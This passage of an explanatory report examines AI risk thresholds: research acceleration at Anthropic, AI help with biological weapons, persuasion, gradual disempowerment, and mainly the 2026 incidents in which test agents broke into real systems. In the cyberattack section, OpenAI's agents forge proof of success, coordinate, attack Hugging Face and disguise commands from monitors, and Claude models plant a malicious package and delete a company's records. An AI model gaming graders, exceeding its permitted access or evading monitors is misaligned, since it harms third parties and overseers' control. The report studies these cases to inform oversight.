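- **The AI's work needs no extra checking.** If people have to find and fix its mistakes, the human part grows. The programmers in the 2025 trial lost time overall.
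- **The steps follow one another.** If a team already writes code while it waits for an experiment to finish, faster coding may not bring the end of the project any closer.
- **Faster work means faster progress.** This fails if ideas get harder to find, as the sceptics expect.

The formula also gives the speed-up at a single moment. A company where AI does half the work this year may have it do 80% next year, so a low speed-up today is weak evidence that the bottleneck will last.

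### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One of the 2025 interviewees said the most useful step would be to measure AI's effect directly at the leading companies. METR came close to doing so a year later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment for the work.

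Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The data covered both public and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone show the acceleration much less clearly.

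| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

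METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is close to the result if the causes multiply (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

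These findings conflict less with the rejected research papers than they may seem to, because under the formula research can double in speed while people still do nearly half of the work, including choosing the questions. Four days after the Anthropic assessment, METR (2026) published its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was unsure.

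Anthropic's own threshold is also a doubling, so the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a fuller version it kept private, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

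Adding a number to the threshold did not settle the argument, because the number falls within the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A narrower interval would not solve the specification problem, since the index mostly tracks performance on well-specified tasks. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

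### A fixed line or a duty to report

The forum post that criticised OpenAI's threshold proposed a simpler trigger, under which development should halt when an independent body finds that a model has a two-month time horizon, or about 350 working hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, public models will reach that length in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. But ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is more than one doubling, so it would move that date about four months earlier or later. The trigger depends on the exact level of the horizon, which is the less reliable part of METR's measure.

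The testing would also be slow. If the independent body had three people attempt each of 50 two-month tasks, the attempts would take 25 years of working time in total. It could estimate the human times instead, as METR now does for most of its longest tasks, but a company facing a halt would dispute the estimates.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the two-month line could be crossed after the event it was meant to prevent. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. A shorter horizon would give more warning, but it would also raise the chance of halting development over a model that makes little difference to research. One interviewee at a leading company expected any near-term threshold to have this problem and thought it would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

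Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed lines, often without being asked. "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines," said one, a researcher at a nonprofit. Companies would have to report regularly on how far they had automated their research and how they used their unreleased models. A regulator could then look at several imperfect measures together, without deciding in advance which number marks the start of danger. Reporting would also cover models that a company never sells. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep their most research-capable models to themselves.

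Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks of work, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page safety report does not mention this. METR saw far more at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to give it access, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. A legal duty to disclose could give a regulator the unredacted evidence even if trade secrets stayed out of the public version. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

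Reporting makes it more likely that someone will recognise dangerous acceleration, but it does not commit anyone to act. Anthropic was not obliged to slow down when METR published its estimate. A fixed line settles the response in advance, whereas a regulator who relies on reports has to choose one after seeing the figures, and at the current rate time horizons would more than triple during a six-month consultation. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring reports from the start and attaching light duties, such as an outside review, to an early and rather uncertain threshold. A false alarm would then do little harm, and the regulator would already have the evidence if it later had to decide whether to order a halt.

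## Biological weapons and persuasion: two thresholds compared

A threshold for AI help with biological weapons is both easy to grasp and important, because everybody knows what an epidemic is and an engineered one could kill millions of people. Self-replication and research acceleration suggest a trade-off between these two qualities, but biological weapons are a good reason to doubt that it is a general rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for help with biological weapons. Mass persuasion is just as familiar, but the same companies disagree about whether it should have a threshold.

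### Why biological weapons suit a threshold

The release of a pathogen has a date, a place and victims, although investigators cannot always trace an outbreak, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, so a red line for AI only has to extend that ban.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It then killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A lack of know-how seems to have been one of the obstacles to making the biological weapons, and a good enough AI adviser might remove it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that most things a terrorist could do might kill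 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had just killed millions.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. Because the threshold rests on a comparison, researchers can test it, at least in principle, by giving one group of novices an AI, withholding it from another, and seeing which group gets further with a harmless substitute task.

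### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Everyone could search the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

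Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them, but it probably did not multiply them by five.

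Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as novices without it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A company relying only on written tests could conclude that its model had crossed the threshold long before the model made much difference in a laboratory.

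The gap may be closing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with a team from SecureBio and the think tank RAND to review the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Bad advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, had therefore held the novices back. Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, but the trial's reassuring result is already out of date as a guide to current models.

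A newer trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), used a different comparison. Twenty novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. Ten used Beam, a model then awaiting release, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The developer treats the result as one input among several and acknowledges that it is not statistically significant.

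Comparing a new model with a rival is a reasonable way to measure how much one more release adds to the danger, but it is a poor basis for a red line because small increases compound. If each of five successive models makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before it, together they multiply the novice's chances by 3.7. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to reproduce over time, since few people now work as they did in 2021.

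Even a clear trial result would not directly measure the risk of an outbreak. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone with the necessary skills would still have to want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid the police.

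Some biosecurity researchers think trials should test experts rather than novices. Novices far outnumber experts, but a trained biologist starts much closer to being able to build a weapon and can spot bad advice, so AI might make experts dangerous first. In that case, a red line based on novices would come too late. Trials with experts are harder to design, and nobody appears to have published one that measures how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

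### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold or that the company could not yet confirm was far enough below one. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was not saying the model was definitely risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

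Anthropic had some evidence from its own trials, in which biosecurity experts graded novices' work and those using Opus 4 did significantly better than those using Google search or earlier models. The safeguards included separate AI systems that scan conversations for weapons-related requests, as well as limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The company said it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

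The independent laboratory trial started about a month after the release, and its results came out the following February. With hindsight, Anthropic may well have acted early, since the best mid-2025 models gave novices only a modest benefit, if any. But if the company had waited for that evidence, it would have sold the model for nine months without the extra protection. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people who ran the trial, argues that rigorous trials are too slow for commercial release schedules and that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

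Cautious filters also catch harmless requests. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology filters on Claude Fable 5, which had been passing harmless questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these handoffs by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and that the users who benefit include people trying to understand their symptoms or lab results. These false alarms are an irritation, and occasionally a real loss, but a company can tolerate them when the response is only a filter.

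The same uncertainty has since arisen at a second, higher threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, puts the models below CB-2 but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, reaches the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Outside reviewers agreed with the September decision but pointed out that it depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts.

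Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also agreed that the November model was below CB-2, but complained that the scores keep rising and Anthropic has not explained what score would be high enough. So even for the major danger that is easiest to grasp, Anthropic finds it hard to locate its own threshold. People can easily picture an attack, but the company has to judge the probability that someone could carry it out, and that probability rises gradually.

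### Persuasion leaves one list and joins others

OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk in its first framework: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company would no longer assess before release whether a model could manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. Instead, it would rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on looking for misuse after release.

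OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. An outcome is net new if people could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. The table applies these criteria to biological weapons and persuasion. The judgements are rough and are not OpenAI's.

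| OpenAI's criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, but with more steps between cause and harm |
| Measurable | Partly, through slow trials | Easily for one conversation, poorly for a society |
| Severe | Yes, up to millions of deaths | Possibly, for example through a stolen election or mass violence |
| Net new | Yes, if novices can succeed | Propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversation with millions of people is new |
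| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not, since opponents can answer and voters can change their minds |

Persuasion does worst on the last criterion, and OpenAI's position has some merit. Whether a persuasive model does harm depends on who uses it, on which audience and through which accounts. A company may learn more about this by monitoring real influence operations than by testing a model before release. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, not what people do with open-weight models, and by the time it finds a campaign, the messages have already gone out.

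In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide part of the answer to persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI from testing for it. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the company's argument. The response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

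Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical capability level for "harmful manipulation". It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said that the new level built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, which suggests that it considered the subject measurable enough to include.

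The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, loss of control and cyberattack. This category covers AI that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, which could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. OpenAI removed this risk from its own framework, but it has signed the code, which covers the risk in Europe.

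### How persuasive are the models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompting increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. Both methods worked by getting models to put more information in their arguments, and the more persuasive models also made more false claims.

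This complicates a threshold that a company tests only once, before release. If much of a model's persuasive power comes from later training and prompting, a customer may be able to increase it after the test. So an evaluator would have to train the model for persuasion as hard as a determined propagandist would before testing it.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured AI's effect on both opinions and actions. Earlier studies had found that AI could shift attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and the new experiments found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well. The risk can therefore no longer be dismissed on the grounds that AI changes only people's survey answers. However, participants in an experiment have agreed to talk to the model, whereas most voters ignore most of the political messages they receive.

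How much this matters in an election depends on how many people a campaign can reach:

votes changed = people reached × share who change their vote

In a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, a campaign gets 500,000 of them to talk to a model, and one in 50 switches from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 switched votes move the margin by 0.2 percentage points. Making the model 51% more persuasive raises the number of switched votes to 15,100. Reaching ten times as many people with the original model raises it to 100,000, which moves the margin by two points. Rival campaigns would use similar models, so the effects might partly cancel out.

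A threshold on persuasiveness would therefore miss the larger factor in this example. Such a threshold is also hard to set, because nothing visible happens when a model goes from persuading one listener in 50 to persuading one in 40. Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion is closer to the problem because it is about cost-effectiveness, and low cost lets a campaign reach so many people.

### Harms that build up without a crossing

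Persuasion at least has a measurable effect per conversation, but some researchers worry about harms in which no single model, use or event is the dangerous one. On the conventional view, an existential catastrophe is decisive. A superintelligent system does something overwhelming, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that a catastrophe could also be accumulative. Smaller harms, which people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, would accumulate and weaken society until an ordinary shock made it collapse.

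*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen even if no AI rebels. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not run without people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute, each company and ministry has a reason to adopt it, and those that refuse fall behind. People then lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI.

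A capability threshold would have trouble catching gradual loss of control. Imagine a welfare office that uses a model to draft letters, later lets it assess claims and eventually lets it decide appeals. The same model could do all three jobs from the start. Only the authority the office hands over changes, and no test of the model would detect that. Withdrawing one model wouldn't help much either, because a competitor's would replace it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how different AI catastrophes might unfold, also finds no single agent or defining event in gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are still met.

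Critics find these scenarios too loose to guide policy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) asks what mechanisms are supposed to drive the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. It objects that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Yet voters, unions, courts and companies would presumably react along the way, as they have to earlier technologies. Tractors and spreadsheets also replaced human work, so if every labour-saving use of AI counts as a step towards disempowerment, regulators will face constant warnings that they can't act on.

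The objection is a strong argument against using gradual disempowerment as a red line, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger itself, which could be real without having a clear starting point. The danger might count as irremediable under OpenAI's criteria, since people who have lost their influence may have no way to get it back, but it would fail the requirement to be measurable. Governments could try to measure it by tracking society instead of models, for example through the share of income that goes to workers. But that share also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and a clear trend might take years to appear.

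Rules about particular institutions look more workable because an auditor can check compliance without first settling whether humanity is losing control. For example, a law could require that a named official be able to overturn any automated welfare decision within a week, and an auditor could test this by filing appeals and timing the replies.

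## Autonomous cyberattack: what happened when AI agents broke into real systems

A break-in is much easier to recognise than a slow loss of influence because it has a victim and a date. Under the Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattack, no AI should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This red line has been tested more publicly than any other. Between July and September 2026, four leading AI companies confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

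### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an automated attacker had entered its systems and taken more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI worked out that the attacker was its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

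OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anything. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

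METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the proof of success. But they believed the automatic grader would also check the record of their work and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and less to steal answers. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the forged proof would have been enough.

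METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began took part anyway, because they thought it would help the group cheat.

OpenAI reported that the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other service.

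METR's evidence is unusually good for an outside investigation, though it has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use.

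### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that it had found three in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test wrongly and left it connected. Anthropic describes what followed:

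- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
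- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called these events closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. The best evidence for this came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

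Anthropic calls the incidents serious but narrow. Each run involved a single model working on its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to hide anything. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, although METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Other companies had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

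### Harm done and ability shown

Whether any of this crossed the Beijing line depends on whether the damage done or the agents' capability gets more weight. The known damage includes stolen code, exposed credentials and deleted records. This harmed the victims, but probably doesn't amount to "serious financial losses". But the line prohibits being *able* to cause such losses. An attacker with administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's machines could presumably have caused much larger losses, and the agents seem to have done less mainly because they were looking for information about a grader.

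A line worded by harm has the advantage that people can check it afterwards without understanding the technology. Its weakness is that the harm depends partly on luck, on the attacker's aims and on the victim's defences. Suppose that one break-in in 50 leads to serious losses (an invented figure). The chance that ten break-ins include at least one such case is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

On average, the line would not register a crossing until the fiftieth break-in, even if the models had been equally dangerous from the first.

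OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Some outsiders thought the models in the break-in had done this. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" a Critical model, and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It has said it rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below Critical.

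The wording is consistent with both views. Hugging Face has real defences, but somebody would have to decide whether it counts as a well-defended target, and the agents got in partly with credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The definition also refers to what *a model* can do. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore honestly rate a model below Critical when several hundred copies working together would be above it.

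The only OpenAI model to set off the Critical threshold that summer had not attacked anyone. This was Astra, a forthcoming model that did so well in the company's internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI paused work on it. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reported that the company had never before applied the Critical level to one of its own models. The two kinds of wording therefore rank the events differently (the judgements in the table are rough):

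| Event | Serious harm done | Dangerous ability shown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably, by hundreds of agents together |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | Probably not | Partly, since it spread to 15 systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Some, to one victim | Unclear |
| Astra in OpenAI's own tests | None | Possibly at the Critical level |

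### Which rules applied

California's frontier AI law was in force, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. KQED reports that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion is understandable, because regulators want companies to look for dangerous abilities without fearing what they find. But it also exempts the one setting, safety testing, where companies routinely run their strongest models with the filters off.

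OpenAI's policy had a similar gap, because a rating below Critical had little effect on a prototype the company never planned to deploy. In its first public statement, OpenAI promised to take the incident to its safety committees under that policy after finishing its review.

For Astra, by contrast, a threshold did lead to a pause before any known harm, but OpenAI soon began rewriting the policy behind the threshold. The company announced the change on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives both Astra and the break-in as reasons. OpenAI said the policy, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which increases the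 computing power they need by about 20%. The pause was short if, as the name suggests, this is the same Astra whose safety report OpenAI published in September.

Most of the other responses were improvised. OpenAI invited METR in, and Anthropic searched its records although no law required it to. On the same day that the White House was seeking voluntary cooperation, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described the prototype as a model that OpenAI had "released". It had not been released, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. Officials could easily grasp that a break-in had happened and still misunderstand which activity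 they would need to regulate.

The response would have been much more predictable if a foreign government had carried out the same intrusion. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that an intrusion by a government would probably count as a crime under US computer fraud law and lead to an indictment or sanctions.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. The state's frontier AI law was no help, so the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents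 more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

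If the state can persuade the court that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, the lawsuit's legal theory does not require it to show a particular level of harm, such as a billion-dollar loss, or of ability, such as a certain test score. But a court case is slow, and a company cannot know in advance exactly what conduct would lead to one.

### Bad containment or a more dangerous kind of model

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. On this view, the remedy is ordinary computer security, which engineers have understood for decades.

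OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports this view. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the staff on duty traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, fixed the flaw and resumed testing two days later. It says that it next noticed something suspicious on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. California's complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise believes that properly isolating its tests would have prevented all of its incidents.

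The two companies' failures were different, though. Anthropic's partner left a way out of the containment open, while OpenAI had closed one, only for its agents to find another through a previously unknown flaw within about a day of the restart. When agents can defeat the containment, a containment failure is also evidence of how capable they are.

A case at the UK AI Security Institute is even harder to explain as bad containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Better isolation would have prevented these actions, but only by removing that access. Companies routinely give agents internet access, so in ordinary use they depend much more on the model's restraint, and on the filters and monitors that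 were switched off in these tests.

Monitoring may not make up for an agent's lack of restraint. At Hugging Face, agents disguised which command they were running in about 7% of the agent records METR examined. The cases METR found were small trials aimed at the automatic grader, and Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but the same trick would work against a human reader. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims about a simulation.

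One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That seems a fair description of how the agents coordinated and joined an attack they had recognised as wrong. The attack is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the agents were trying to get a passing grade, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether they would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

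To test whether its newer models behave better, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet. Real incidents are more informative, but companies have mostly chosen which ones to disclose themselves. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

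## How people judge vivid and diffuse risks: experiments and surveys

Officials could see at once that the Hugging Face break-in was serious, even when they misdescribed the model behind it. Psychologists have studied for decades why people readily see some dangers as serious but not others. Most of this work predates modern AI, so applying it to red lines takes some guesswork, but it predicts which lines will seem natural to non-specialists.

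### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the best-known findings in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on characteristics such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce more than 50,000 of them to a few underlying dimensions. Two mattered most:

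- **Dread** is high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and falls on people who do not share its benefits.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists.

Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, and dread predicted this better than the other factor did. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected yearly deaths more closely. Slovic's group collected the ratings in 1978 and 1979, and a repeat in 1987 gave similar results.

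The table applies his characteristics to self-exfiltration and research acceleration. The placement is an inference from his descriptions, not a survey result.

| Characteristic | Self-exfiltration | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Feels uncontrollable | Yes, because nobody may be able to recall the copy | Less so, because a company appears to be directing it |
| Brings a catastrophe to mind | Yes | Only after several further steps |
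| People at risk share the benefits | No | Partly, through better medicines and software |
| New | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to observe | Until someone finds a copy | Yes, especially from outside the company |
| Harm comes late | Possibly | Yes, perhaps by years |

Self-exfiltration and research acceleration are both unfamiliar risks, the latter probably more so, but self-exfiltration scores much higher on dread. If dread drives the demand for regulation, the public should ask for a rule against self-exfiltration well before one against research acceleration. Wording could change this, however. "Research acceleration" sounds beneficial, while "AI that redesigns itself beyond human control" describes an extreme version of the same process and is much more frightening.

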